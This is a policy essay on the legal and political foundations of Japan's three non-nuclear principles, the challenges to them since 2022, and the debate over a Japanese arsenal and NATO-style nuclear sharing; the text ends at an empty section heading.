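# Challenges to Japan's non-nuclear principles since 2022, and how long a Japanese pledge to forgo frontier AI would last

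## The three principles, the American umbrella and what binds Japan to each

The three non-nuclear principles are Japan's policy of not possessing nuclear weapons, not producing them and not permitting their introduction into the country. Prime Minister Eisaku Sato declared them in December 1967, and later governments have repeated them. Throughout that time Japan has also relied on the nuclear weapons of its treaty ally, the United States, for its defence. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Japanese politicians have openly questioned the principles. Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's cabinet is revising the security documents in which the government restates them, and aims to finish in December 2026.

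People in this debate often confuse four proposals. Japan could build its own arsenal. It could take part in nuclear sharing, the NATO arrangement in which allies host American nuclear bombs and train to deliver them while the United States keeps custody. It could let American weapons enter the country, most likely on board ships. Or it could keep the three principles but state in writing that they give way in an emergency. The obstacles to a Japanese bomb are a treaty and a statute, which are much stronger than the resolutions and policy that keep American weapons out. Japan's record also shows how a rich and technically able state goes on forgoing a weapon it could build, which makes it a natural comparison for a promise to forgo frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models of the day and the large-scale training that produces them.

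### Sato's statement and its forerunners

Sato spoke on 11 December 1967 to the Budget Committee of the House of Representatives, the lower house of Japan's parliament, the Diet. In the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' English text, *Three Non-Nuclear Principles*, he described it as his responsibility "to achieve and maintain safety in Japan" under the principles and in line with the country's "Peace Constitution", the postwar charter whose Article 9 renounces war. The immediate issue was Okinawa, whose return Sato was negotiating with the United States. The United States had controlled the southern islands since 1945 and kept nuclear weapons there (Kuramitsu, 2026, *Revisiting Japan's Non-Nuclear Principles*). The phrase "three non-nuclear principles" seems to have come slightly later than the policy. Shinohara (篠原, 2019), in *日本社会党による国会質問の一側面*, a study of Socialist questioning in the Diet,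 dates a prime minister's first use of it to 30 January 1968, so the ministry probably added the phrase when it put the December speech into English.

The content was much older. Umebayashi (2004), in *Global Nuclear Disarmament and Northeast Asia Security*, traced each element through the Diet minutes. In March 1954, four weeks after an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini had harmed the crews of Japanese fishing boats, Deputy Prime Minister Taketora Ogata told members that Japan's planned Self-Defense Forces would not have atomic weapons, but that Japan should not interfere with what the American forces in Japan carried. Nobusuke Kishi reversed the position on American forces in 1957. In February, as acting prime minister, he said he would refuse an American atomic unit. In December, as prime minister, he told the upper house that he would never allow American nuclear weapons into Japan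 or equip Japan's own forces with them. He did not want Japan to become a base for major American missiles and so a party to American nuclear strategy.

Umebayashi concludes that by September 1958 all three elements were norms of domestic politics. Non-introduction came last, when a prime minister departed from what the government had told parliament three years earlier.

### The four pillars

On 30 January 1968 Sato presented the principles as the first of four pillars, pausing to deny a shout from the chamber that he was lying. The second was disarmament. Japan wanted nuclear weapons abolished, but since that could not happen at once, it would work for practical steps. The third was defence. The Self-Defense Forces would meet a conventional invasion, and against nuclear threats Japan would "rely upon the U.S. nuclear deterrence", in Umebayashi's translation. The fourth was the peaceful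 use of nuclear energy, which Sato called a national policy priority.

Sato relied on extended deterrence, also called the nuclear umbrella. A nuclear-armed state extends deterrence when it promises to retaliate for an attack on an ally as it would for an attack on itself, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Japan neither owns nor commands the American nuclear force. Its protection depends on whether an adversary believes that an American president would take nuclear risks on Japan's behalf, and that belief can weaken even when the weapons have not changed. The umbrella does not by definition require American warheads on Japanese soil, since the United States can strike from submarines or from its own territory. Where the weapons need to be is a military judgement that changes with the technology and the adversary.

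Sato saw China as the adversary. It had tested its first nuclear weapon in October 1964. Ten days before the test and ten days after it, the defence minister, Junya Koizumi, told the Diet that Japan did not need to change course because it depended on the United States in nuclear matters. Military Strategy Magazine dates the first explicit American promise of a nuclear umbrella for Japan to January 1965, when President Lyndon Johnson received Sato in Washington. Declassified Japanese papers, reported in The Japan Times article *Sato wanted U.S. ready to nuke China*, show that Sato asked Defense Secretary Robert McNamara for immediate nuclear retaliation if war broke out between China and Japan. He added that the United States could launch such an operation immediately from the sea. The newspaper noted that this could be taken as tacit consent to bringing nuclear arms into Japanese territory.

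Sato had the American guarantee before he announced the renunciation, and he presented the two together. In the committee session of December 1967, he told members that he had asked Johnson in 1965, and again on his latest visit, whether the security treaty covered a nuclear attack, and that Johnson had promised to protect Japan against any kind of attack. Umebayashi regards this reliance on American deterrence as Sato's one real innovation, because the other three pillars were already in place. But he also cites Koizumi calling the reliance "our formal policy" in 1964, which slightly weakens that claim. Sato's contribution was to put the reliance on the same list as the renunciation and to justify it by a particular neighbour's nuclear weapons.

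Umebayashi, who led the disarmament group Peace Depot in Yokohama, thinks reliance on American nuclear weapons "kills the impetus" of Japan's non-nuclear principles and disarmament policy. He gives two examples. In August 2001 Japan cut from its own draft resolution at the United Nations a customary phrase urging the early entry into force of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, because Washington had just renounced the treaty. Japan restored the phrase after protests at home and after learning that the United States would not support even the weaker text. In 2003, before talks on North Korea's nuclear programme, Japan asked the United States to keep its nuclear deterrent against North Korea even if Washington gave Pyongyang some form of security assurance, and the United States agreed.

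The American umbrella may be one of the things that keep Japan from building a bomb. In August 2003 Masashi Nishihara, the president of Japan's National Defense Academy, warned in *The Washington Post* that if the United States promised not to attack North Korea with nuclear weapons, Tokyo might no longer be able to rely on the alliance and might then develop a retaliatory force of its own. Umebayashi instead cites the article as a sign of how Japanese officials hold disarmament back. Kuramitsu, like Nishihara, links deterrence to Japanese restraint, arguing that firmer deterrence of China and North Korea would lower Japan's incentive to seek its own weapons. Sato seems not to have taken the umbrella for granted, since she writes that he secretly explored from 1968 to 1970 whether Japan could and should develop the means to make nuclear weapons.

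The tension therefore falls mainly on the third principle, non-introduction. American protection removes Japan's main reason to possess or produce nuclear weapons, so the umbrella and the first two principles support each other. But the United States may want to move the weapons it would use to defend Japan through Japanese ports and waters, and a government that has asked for its protection is badly placed to object. As a remedy, Umebayashi proposed a nuclear-weapon-free zone of Japan and the two Koreas, with security assurances from the United States, Russia and China. Such a treaty would have bound Japan to all three principles and provided a substitute for the umbrella. He made the proposal before North Korea's first nuclear test, in 2006, and the treaty would now require North Korea to give up its nuclear weapons.

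### What bars a Japanese weapon

Sato invoked the Peace Constitution, but successive cabinets have read Article 9 as permitting, in principle, even nuclear weapons, so long as they stay within the minimum that self-defence requires. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) and the Atomic Energy Basic Act bind Japan more firmly.

Under Article II of the NPT, a state that joins without nuclear weapons agrees not to make or otherwise acquire them, and not to accept them or control over them from anyone. Under Article III, it accepts international inspection of its nuclear material so that other states have some chance of noticing a breach. These articles cover possession and production, but not the presence of another state's weapons on its territory, provided that the other state keeps control of them.

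Japan signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty on 3 February 1970, shortly before it came into force, but did not ratify it until 1976. According to the Japan Atomic Energy Agency's *我が国の取組み*, those who wanted to wait objected that the text did not spell out the nuclear powers' duty to disarm or the security of states without nuclear weapons. They also objected that it treated nuclear and non-nuclear states unequally in the peaceful use of nuclear energy, that it ran for a long term, and that China and France had stayed outside. The government signed anyway because nearly a hundred states had already done so, and it feared that holding back would create the false impression that Japan meant to build or own nuclear weapons. It also expected to press its views on disarmament and nuclear energy more effectively if it signed before the treaty took effect.

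That concern for reputation is still part of what keeps Japan in the treaty. In *Statement by Japan*, Kunimitsu (2026) told the treaty's review conference, in the fiftieth year after ratification, that Japan was and would remain "a guardian of the NPT". Her speech, which included a message from Takaichi, contained no reference to the three principles. They are a domestic commitment, and the other governments at the conference cannot legally require Japan to keep them.

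Article X of the treaty also allows a party to withdraw if it judges for itself that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. It must give three months' notice to the other parties and to the United Nations Security Council, and state what the events are. North Korea announced its withdrawal under this article in 2003. For Japan, the delay and the public explanation would matter more than the legal test, because in three months allies could apply pressure, neighbours could react and the cabinet could fall.

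It is less clear who in Tokyo would have to approve a withdrawal. The Constitution requires the Diet's approval to conclude a treaty but has no provision for leaving one. In December 2018 the cabinet decided to take Japan out of the International Whaling Commission without first seeking the Diet's approval, which is a precedent for the executive acting alone, though on a much less important matter.

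The Atomic Energy Basic Act, which the Diet passed in December 1955, adds a domestic barrier. Article 2 limits the research, development and use of atomic energy to "peaceful purposes". Politicians had proposed Japan's first reactor budget the day after the bomb test at Bikini. Umebayashi found no speaker in the Diet who objected to giving up the military option. Members worried instead that the government might secretly divert the technology. In 2012 the Diet added national security to the aims that nuclear safety should serve, but kept the limit to peaceful purposes.

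Because the Act is an ordinary law, a majority in each house could amend Article 2, and if the upper house refused, two thirds of the lower house could override it. Japan would still be bound by the treaty, so a cabinet that wanted a Japanese weapon would have to both amend the Act and leave the treaty, in public.

### What keeps American weapons out

No comparable treaty or statute binds Japan to non-introduction. The Diet never enacted the three principles as law, as Kuramitsu notes. It passed a series of resolutions instead. The House of Representatives adopted the first on 24 November 1971, as part of the settlement over Okinawa. The Japanese text appears in Okinawa Prefecture's *沖縄の米軍基地問題に関する主な国会決議・閣議決定*, a collection of parliamentary and cabinet decisions on the American bases. The resolution has two clauses. In one, the House held that the government should observe the three principles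 and make clear by suitable means that no nuclear weapons were in Okinawa when the islands were returned and that none would enter afterwards. In the other, it asked for early steps to reduce the bases there.

The foreign affairs committees of both houses passed further resolutions in 1976, as did the full House of Representatives in 1978 and both full houses in 1982, according to 国家安全保障戦略WT's *非核三原則について* (2022), a working team's memo on the website of the former foreign minister Katsuya Okada. The lower house committee's resolution, passed on 27 April 1976 as Japan prepared to ratify the NPT, used the strongest language. It called on the government to carry out the principles "as established national policy, under all circumstances", which is hard to reconcile with an emergency exception.

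A resolution of this kind expresses the will of the house that passes it. It creates no offence or penalty, and its political force depends on how far ministers say they are bound by it. Japan Press Weekly's *Three Non-nuclear Principles have been confirmed by successive governments as 'national policy'*, an article from the Communist Party's English-language press, quotes some emphatic statements. Takeo Miki said in 1975 that no future cabinet must alter the principles. Takeo Fukuda compared them to the Constitution in February 1978. The following month he said that because the Diet had called for their strict observance, any government had to defend them "as long as the resolution is in place". This constrains governments, but only while the resolution stands. The house that passed it could replace it with another, and Fukuda's argument would then no longer apply.

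In 2002 his son Yasuo Fukuda, then chief cabinet secretary, said at a press conference that the principles could change. The uproar led to a special sitting of the Diet, where he affirmed in front of Prime Minister Junichiro Koizumi that they could not. Umebayashi observes that he gave no reason for the correction. The episode suggests that the barrier to changing the principles in those years was the expected reaction, since neither man pointed to a legal rule that would have stopped a cabinet from doing so.

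Sato also declared three principles on arms exports in 1967, and both houses passed a resolution on the subject in 1981. In April 2014 Shinzo Abe's cabinet replaced those principles with more permissive rules by its own decision, the kind of change Sato had indicated was possible. Public support for the nuclear principles is much stronger, but they have the same legal form.

One agreement with the United States does bear on American nuclear weapons. An exchange of notes that accompanied the 1960 security treaty requires Washington to consult Tokyo before making major changes in the equipment of its forces in Japan. The two governments turned out to disagree on whether this covered visiting ships with nuclear weapons on board. Even on Japan's reading, which covered them, consultation lets Japan refuse but does not oblige it to, and the refusal comes from cabinet policy.

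The table shows who could undo each principle. Diet resolutions and cabinet policy support all three, so for possession and production the table lists only the stronger barriers.

| Principle | What holds it in place | Who could change it | By what act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not possessing | NPT, Article II | The cabinet; the Constitution is silent on the Diet's part | Three months' notice of withdrawal under Article X, with reasons |
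| | Atomic Energy Basic Act, Article 2 | The Diet | An amending law |
| Not producing | NPT, Articles II and III | The cabinet, as above | The same notice of withdrawal |
| | Atomic Energy Basic Act, Article 2 | The Diet | An amending law |
| Not permitting introduction | Diet resolutions, 1971 to 1982 | The house that passed each one | A new resolution; the old ones carry no legal penalty if a cabinet departs from them |
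| | Cabinet policy | The cabinet | A cabinet decision, or a new statement of policy to the Diet |

### The National Security Strategy

The Government of Japan's *National Security Strategy of Japan* (2022) sets out the cabinet's current policy. Its fundamental principles commit the government to keeping an exclusively defensive posture, not becoming a military power that threatens others, and "observing the Three Non-Nuclear Principles". The next numbered item describes the alliance with the United States, "including the provision of extended deterrence", as the cornerstone of national security policy. The strategy thus retains both Sato's renunciation of nuclear weapons and his reliance on American deterrence, without indicating which should take priority if they conflict.

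The government describes the Strategy as its "supreme national security policy document", meaning that it ranks highest among policy papers. It guides fields including diplomacy, defence and economic security, and is accompanied by the National Defense Strategy and the Defense Buildup Program. According to the Ministry of Defense's *Strategic Documents of National Security and Defense*, the National Security Council decided on all three on 16 December 2022 and the cabinet approved them. The Diet did not enact them. They direct ministries and inform budgets, and a cabinet can replace them by the same procedure, as the 2022 Strategy replaced one from 2013.

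The Diet's resolutions would stand, without the force of law, whether the cabinet dropped the sentence on the principles or kept it. The wording still matters because it is the most authoritative record of what the cabinet currently considers itself committed to. Miki had spoken of the principles as something no later cabinet might change, but current ministers have chosen their terms with some care while the revision goes on. Jiji Press, in *Japan Reaffirms Commitment to Three Non-Nuclear Principles* (2025), quoted Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara as saying that the government was firmly maintaining the principles "as a policy". A month earlier, Kuramitsu reports, Takaichi had called them a policy guideline "at this stage" and declined to tell the Diet whether they would appear in the new documents.

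## The argument from threat and the call for Japan's own weapons

Politicians and officials who want to loosen the principles usually argue that Japan is in danger. It has three nuclear-armed neighbours, China, North Korea and Russia, whose forces or threats have grown. They cite Ukraine, which gave up the nuclear weapons on its territory, as an example of what can happen to a state without them. They also argue that the United States is less certain than it once was to fight a nuclear power for an ally. They conclude that Japan needs more than its present policy provides, but they differ on how much more. Some want only closer consultation with Washington, while an official in the prime minister's office said in December 2025 that Japan should possess nuclear weapons.

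### Three nuclear-armed neighbours

China's arsenal has grown fastest. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, estimates that China had about 620 warheads in January 2026, up from about 600 a year earlier. In 2020 the Pentagon estimated that it had in the low 200s. *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) also gives 620, but this is not independent confirmation because the same two researchers led both studies. They could not reproduce the Pentagon's count of more than 600 from the forces outsiders can observe unless they assigned up to 160 warheads to newly built missile silos.

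Forecasts of China's arsenal are less reliable than counts of its current warheads. The Pentagon expects China to have more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, even though it reported in 2025 that production had slowed. Its last three reports have left out an earlier projection of about 1,500 by 2035. Kristensen and colleagues point out that American agencies have overestimated China's arsenal before. A 1984 study projected more than 800 warheads by 1994, and a 1999 study projected more than 460 by 2020, over twice the number the Pentagon reported that year. Even 1,500 warheads would be less than half the current American stockpile.

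For Japan, the type of weapon matters as much as the total. Much of the recent construction is for intercontinental missiles, whose obvious targets are in the United States. Chinese nuclear missiles have been able to reach Japan for about half a century, so the new ones affect it mainly by putting American cities at greater risk. The DF-26, an intermediate-range missile, threatens Japan more directly. It can carry either a conventional or a nuclear warhead, and a country under attack could not be sure which was coming. The Pentagon believes China is probably also developing warheads of less than 10 kilotons, smaller than the Hiroshima bomb, which would suit such a missile.

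China still appears to store nearly all its warheads away from their launchers. Kristensen and Korda estimate that at most 34 were with operational forces in January 2026. China has also promised since 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. Japanese planners give that promise little weight, and China's conduct has not reassured them. In September 2024, for example, China notified the United States and France but not Japan before it test-fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific.

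Japanese advocates of a stronger deterrent cite China's missile launches of 4 August 2022 more often than any other event. China fired ballistic missiles into the seas around Taiwan after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the American House of Representatives, visited the island. Japan's defence ministry counted nine missiles and said that five had come down in Japan's exclusive economic zone, the first to do so. Such a zone extends up to 200 nautical miles from the coast and gives a state rights over fish and minerals, but it is not the state's territory. China replied that the two countries had never agreed on the boundary there. The missiles carried no nuclear warheads, but they showed that a war over Taiwan would reach the waters around Japan's south-western islands, where American forces have important bases.

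North Korea has far fewer warheads than China, and outsiders know less about them. Kristensen and Korda estimate that it had assembled about 60 by January 2026 and had enough nuclear material for at least 90. In August President Donald Trump said that it had 57. A day later South Korea's defence minister, Ahn Gyu-back, told his parliament that the usual estimate was 80 to 120, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea typically estimated to have 80-120 nuclear weapons* (2026). He later said the range came from a private research institute. All these figures are consistent with a growing arsenal, and the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, has promised to expand it further. On 25 November 2026 he toured production sites and called for more branches of his forces to deploy tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use in battle, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *NKorea's Kim Urges Wider Tactical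 Nuclear Weapons Deployment on Facility Tour* (2026), citing Reuters and North Korean state media.

The law North Korea adopted in September 2022 is a better guide to the danger to Japan than the warhead count. It allows the leadership to use nuclear weapons to seize the initiative in a war, or if it judges that an attack on itself or its nuclear command is imminent, even a non-nuclear one. If an enemy endangers the command system, a nuclear strike is to follow automatically. The law exempts states without nuclear weapons, unless they join a nuclear power in attacking North Korea. Japan could easily lose that exemption in a Korean war, because American forces would operate from bases in Japan. North Korea says it has a warhead small enough for a short-range missile that could hit two of those bases, Iwakuni and Sasebo.

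Russia has roughly 4,400 usable warheads, far more than the other two, but the State Department reported in March 2026 that it saw no sign of a large increase in Russia's tactical weapons. Japan's alarm has more to do with Russia's conduct. Russia made nuclear threats while invading a neighbour, and it has an unresolved dispute with Japan over the islands north-east of Hokkaido. The last treaty limiting Russian and American long-range nuclear forces also expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

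The evidence therefore supports the claim that the threat to Japan is growing. China has increased the number and reach of its weapons, North Korea has increased its numbers and changed its doctrine, and Russia has become more threatening in its behaviour. It is less clear that Japanese warheads would reduce the danger. North Korea's law makes Japan a possible target because of the American bases there, and those bases would presumably remain if Japan had its own warheads.

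### What Ukraine gave up

Russia's invasion of Ukraine changed many Japanese people's views on defence. The Stimson Center, a research organisation in Washington, interviewed Japanese officials and military officers between February and August 2023 for its report *Japan's Strategic Future and Implications for the US-Japan Alliance*. The interviewees largely agreed that the public had taken the invasion as a warning. Some politicians and conservative commentators concluded that Ukraine could have deterred Russia if it had kept its nuclear weapons.

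When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine was left with about 1,900 strategic (long-range) warheads and a larger number of tactical ones. On paper it had the third largest nuclear arsenal in the world, but it could not fire the strategic missiles because commanders in Moscow held the launch codes. Officers in Kyiv could at most have obstructed a launch. The tactical weapons had gone to Russia by May 1992, and the last strategic warheads followed in 1996.

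To use the weapons it inherited as a deterrent, Ukraine would have had to defeat the locks or rebuild the warheads, then maintain them without the Russian plants that had made them. The Stimson Center says Ukraine gave them up because it lacked the money and expertise to maintain them. Many of the missiles had also been built to cross the Arctic to the United States, so they were poorly suited to hitting nearby Russian targets. Ukraine therefore gave up only a possible deterrent. It had large missile factories and trained physicists and might have gained control of the weapons in time, but it would have had to do so during an economic collapse and against the opposition of both Moscow and Washington.

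In the Budapest Memorandum of December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised in return to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. Russia broke that promise in 2014 and again in 2022. The United States and Britain had not promised to fight for Ukraine and did not do so. A Japanese reader can fairly conclude that a nuclear power's promise of restraint offers little protection once that power wants something badly enough.

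That conclusion does not apply to Japan, because the 1960 security treaty binds the United States to act against an armed attack on Japanese-administered territory. The United States also keeps more troops in Japan than in any other foreign country. Poland and the Baltic states are closer parallels. They border Russia and have no nuclear weapons, but they belong to NATO, and Russia has not invaded them. Abe himself argued in 2022 that Russia would not have attacked Ukraine if Ukraine had been a NATO member, which is a reason to value an alliance but does little to support building a national arsenal.

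The same war gives advocates of a Japanese bomb a better argument. President Joe Biden ruled out sending American troops even before the invasion began, and he later implied that Russia's nuclear weapons were the reason. If Russia's weapons kept the United States from fighting for Ukraine, China's might keep it from fighting for Japan. The precedent is imperfect because Ukraine was not an American ally, but the officials the Stimson Center interviewed had noticed it.

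### Doubts about the American guarantee

When Lyndon Johnson gave Sato his promise in 1965, China had no missile that could reach the United States. An American president could have retaliated against China for Japan with little risk to Americans at home. Today a president who did so would risk losing American cities, and North Korea is working to pose the same threat. Strategists call this danger decoupling, because an adversary that can strike the United States may hope to separate it from its allies. Diplomatic statements cannot remove the problem, which comes from the range of the missiles. European governments faced it in the 1950s and 1960s, when the Soviet Union gained the ability to strike the United States, and it was one of France's reasons for building its own nuclear force.

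American politics has added to the doubt. The Stimson Center traces part of it to Trump's first term, when he treated alliances as transactions, and part to Biden's caution over Ukraine. It also found uncertainty in Tokyo about what would trigger an American military response, nuclear or otherwise. A Reuters investigation published in August 2025, after Trump had returned to office, found that politicians and the public were becoming more willing to loosen the three principles, partly because they doubted American guarantees under him. Arab News' *Japan reaffirms no-nukes pledge after senior official suggests acquiring weapons* (2025) summarises the investigation's findings.

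Over the same years, the two governments did much to strengthen the guarantee. Since 2010, officials have met in the Extended Deterrence Dialogue, a regular consultation on how American forces, including nuclear ones, would protect Japan. The United States began to hold some sessions at its nuclear bases. In June 2023 the delegations met at Whiteman Air Force Base in Missouri, the home of the B-2 stealth bomber, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Joint Statement on U.S.-Japan Extended Deterrence Dialogue*. A year later they met at an intercontinental missile base in Wyoming, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US and Japan Express Concern Over China's Nuclear Force Expansion*. In July 2024 the foreign and defence ministers themselves discussed the subject in Tokyo, as described in the Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Joint Statement of the U.S.-Japan ministerial meeting on extended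 deterrence* (2024).

In December 2024 Japan and the United States announced their first guidelines for extended deterrence but kept the text secret. *Japan, U.S. Announce Guidelines to Deepen Extended Deterrence* (Kuramitsu, 2025) cites a Yomiuri Shimbun report that the two countries will communicate about any American use of nuclear weapons through the body that already coordinates their forces. According to the newspaper, no earlier document had set out a Japanese part in American decisions on nuclear use. The English version of the Yomiuri story, *Japan, US to communicate on possible use of nuclear weapons* (The Japan News, 2024), adds that the foreign ministry withheld the details because they contain classified military information.

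Trump's administration has continued both the nuclear assurances and the meetings about them. In February 2025 he and Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba issued a statement committing the United States to defend Japan with its full range of capabilities, including nuclear ones. The *Joint Statement on the June 2026 Japan-U.S. Extended Deterrence Dialogue* (2026), from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, repeats the commitment. Officers from the American nuclear command attended that meeting. The Japanese side reported on the revision of its three security documents, and the delegations ran what they called a routine tabletop exercise, in which participants talk through an imagined crisis. In 2023, senior Japanese officers had complained to the Stimson Center that tabletop exercises in Japan did not cover nuclear weapons at all.

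These steps give Japan a way to state its views in a crisis. They do not let it veto or order an American strike, and they cannot oblige a future president to risk one. Still, they are evidence against the simplest version of the argument, that the American guarantee has steadily weakened, because procedures that one administration set up have survived under a successor who is sceptical of alliances. It remains uncertain whether a president would order a strike, which no ally has ever been able to know in advance.

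### The official's remark of December 2025

On 18 December 2025 a senior official in the prime minister's office who advised Takaichi on security told reporters that Japan should possess nuclear weapons. The news organisations that reported the remark did not name him. *'Japan should possess nuclear weapons', an unnamed senior government official suggests* (Azhari, 2025) gives the fullest account of his reasons. He pointed to China's growing nuclear power, Russia's threats and North Korea's programme, questioned whether Japan could trust American nuclear protection, and said that "in the end, we can only rely on ourselves."

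He presented his view that Japan needed nuclear weapons as a personal opinion, not as a plan. He acknowledged that Japan belonged to the NPT, and said that acquiring nuclear weapons was not like buying something in a shop. Jiji Press' *Senior Japan Official Backs Possession of Nuclear Weapons* (2025) reports that he also thought reviewing nuclear policy under Takaichi would be difficult, because the political risks were high and the country had not debated the question. He believed Takaichi had no intention of reviewing any of the three principles.

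At a press conference the next day, Chief Cabinet Secretary Kihara repeated that the administration firmly upheld the principles, but he would not comment on the remark or on whether the official would keep his post. According to Jiji Press' *Opposition Seeks Dismissal of Govt Official over N-Arms Remark* (2025), the government planned to watch the public reaction and wait for the matter to settle.

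Opposition leaders demanded that he go. Yoshihiko Noda, a former prime minister who led the Constitutional Democratic Party, said it was a problem for someone with such ideas to be close to the prime minister, and noted that Takaichi had not explicitly said she stood by the principles. Tetsuo Saito, who represented a Hiroshima constituency and led Komeito, the ruling party's former coalition partner, called the remark grounds for dismissal. The Communist leader, Tomoko Tamura, also wanted Takaichi to declare that she would strictly observe the principles as national policy.

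Takaichi's Liberal Democratic Party (LDP) was divided, and only some of its members called for the official's removal. Gen Nakatani, a former defence minister, said that officials should not air personal opinions lightly. Taro Kono, another former defence minister, objected to treating the subject as taboo and wrote that Japan should reach a conclusion after discussing the advantages and disadvantages of possession. Fumio Kishida, the LDP prime minister from 2021 to 2024, defended the principles. Ara's *Japan breaks its taboo on nuclear weapons* (2025) reports that he said governments of different political leanings had upheld them as state policy. He may have been responding to the wider policy review as much as to the official.

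Some observers saw the remark as a deliberate test of opinion. Stephen Nagy, a political scientist at the International Christian University in Tokyo, told Reuters that "trial balloons" of this kind could help build a consensus for changes in security policy. The reports contain no evidence that Takaichi or her staff planned the remark, and the official's own pessimism about a policy review counts against the theory. Still, a person with regular access to the prime minister held this view and was willing to voice it to journalists, and the government left the official unpunished for at least a day while insisting that its policy had not changed.

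### The case for an arsenal

The best argument for a Japanese bomb starts from the risk of decoupling, in which China or North Korea might doubt that an American president would sacrifice Los Angeles for Tokyo. They would not doubt that a Japanese government might retaliate if Tokyo were destroyed. A Japanese force could therefore deter an attack even if it were much smaller than the American one, as long as part of it could survive a first strike. Britain and France have long justified their own forces in similar terms, and both stayed allied with the United States. On this view, a Japanese arsenal would supplement the American nuclear guarantee and would matter most if that guarantee failed.

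Supporters can add that Japan is unusually well placed to build a nuclear weapon. It has a large nuclear industry, space rockets and a stock of separated plutonium. The Stimson Center lists three objections that commentators used to raise: the memory of the atomic bombings, the gap between running civilian reactors and making weapons, and the expense. The gap in skills would delay a programme more than prevent it. Expense has become a weaker objection since 2022, when Japan decided to raise annual defence spending from 5.4 trillion yen to 8.9 trillion by the 2027 fiscal year. The memory of the bombings still shapes opinion, and most of the public opposes a Japanese bomb.

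### The objections

Japan would have to withdraw from the NPT before it could lawfully build nuclear weapons. A secret programme would mean hiding nuclear material from international inspectors who know the Japanese industry well. Either course would damage a treaty that also restrains Japan's neighbours, most obviously South Korea. In August 2026 Ahn told his parliament that Seoul had no intention of developing nuclear weapons, but a Japanese withdrawal would strengthen the position of South Koreans who want them.

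A weapons programme would also hurt Japan's electricity supply. Japan imports all its uranium, and its suppliers sell it on condition that Japan uses it for peaceful purposes. Under a 1988 agreement, the United States may end nuclear cooperation and demand back the material and equipment it has supplied if Japan breaks its safeguards obligations or explodes a nuclear device. Reactors run for about a year between refuellings and utilities hold some fuel in reserve, so losing imports would not cut the power supply immediately. But the government wants nuclear power to provide about a fifth of Japan's electricity by 2040, and a weapons programme could prevent that.

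If Japan decided to build nuclear weapons, the most dangerous period would be before it deployed a force that could survive an attack. Japan's people and industry are concentrated in a few coastal cities, and a handful of land-based missiles would be tempting targets. Submarines would be safer, but Japan has none that carry nuclear missiles and would need many years to build them. Until then, an adversary might see a reason to strike early. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. North Korea's 2022 law, which provides for acting against an imminent attack, makes the risk harder to dismiss.

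China already portrays Japanese armament as under way. At a press conference in June 2026, defence ministry spokesman Zhang Xiaogang said the danger of a nuclear-armed Japan was no longer potential but present. He cited the 44.4 tonnes of separated plutonium that Japan holds at home and abroad, according to *美日举行"延伸威慑"对话加强合作，国防部回应* (Huanqiu, 2026), a Chinese state outlet's report of the exchange. Most of that plutonium is in Britain and France, and all of it is under international safeguards. Zhang's statement is evidence of how Beijing would present a Japanese weapons programme, but weak evidence of what Japan is doing. A government that makes such claims about a civilian stockpile would have a ready justification for countermeasures if Japan began to make warheads.

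Japan's alliance with the United States and the American troops nearby ought to discourage an attack on Japanese nuclear sites, but a weapons programme would strain that alliance. American law requires the president to impose sanctions, including an end to arms sales, on any state outside the five recognised nuclear powers that explodes a nuclear device. President Bill Clinton imposed them on India and Pakistan in 1998, though Congress soon allowed him to waive most of them, and a later president might be more lenient still with Japan. Even so, Japan relies on the United States for much of its early warning, for missile defence components and for the Tomahawk cruise missiles it is buying.

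This is a problem for the official's reasoning. Japan has much to lose by endangering the American guarantee if it is still strong, and would face years without reliable protection if it is weak. The case for an arsenal works best in the narrow range of cases where the guarantee is strong enough to cover Japan while it builds but too weak to trust afterwards. Open American help would widen that range considerably. Washington helped Britain with its nuclear force, but the statements of 2025 and 2026 offer Japan American protection and contain no hint of support for a Japanese bomb. Without such help, the objections to an arsenal outweigh the case for one on present evidence. That would change if the United States clearly withdrew from the alliance, because Japan would then have lost most of what a weapons programme puts at risk.

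### Weaker remedies for the same dangers

Someone can accept the whole argument about neighbours, Ukraine and the United States without supporting a Japanese bomb. South Korea's government takes this view. The country borders North Korea, depends on the same ally and heard the same remarks from Trump, but Ahn's answer was to strengthen defence within its existing nuclear deterrence arrangement with the United States.

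Japan has mostly gone the same way. In 2022 it decided to acquire missiles that could strike launch sites and other military targets in enemy territory. Senior defence officials and former military chiefs told the Stimson Center that policymakers had China chiefly in mind, although the public debate focused on North Korea. In October 2026 Japan told the United States that it planned to strengthen its capacity for denial defence, according to the Nippon.com report *Japan Tells U.S. of Plans to Boost Denial Defense Capabilities* (2026). Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, whereas denial means persuading an adversary that the attack would fail. Conventional forces can do this against an invasion or a blockade, but they cannot offer the same assurance against a nuclear strike, because a single missile that got through would be a catastrophe. Denial therefore reduces Japan's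 reliance on the US nuclear umbrella without replacing it.

Other proposals are meant to make the American promise more credible. Closer consultation would give Japan more influence over decisions that the United States would still make. Some LDP lawmakers want to let American submarines or other platforms bring nuclear weapons into Japan, because they believe nearby weapons would look more likely to be used. That would challenge the third principle but not the bans on possession and production. Abe's February 2022 proposal went further, towards a Japanese role in delivering American bombs, and opened the public debate almost four years before the official spoke.

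## Nuclear sharing: what Abe proposed and why it was refused

On 27 February 2022, three days after Russia invaded Ukraine, Shinzo Abe said on television that Japan should discuss NATO-style nuclear sharing. Abe had stepped down as prime minister in 2020 but still led the LDP's largest faction, according to The Japan Times. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida rejected the idea the next day. His successors, Shigeru Ishiba and Sanae Takaichi, had both shown some interest in it before taking office, but neither pursued it afterwards. This is largely because NATO's arrangement gives a host country less than some Japanese supporters of the idea believed.

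### What NATO members share

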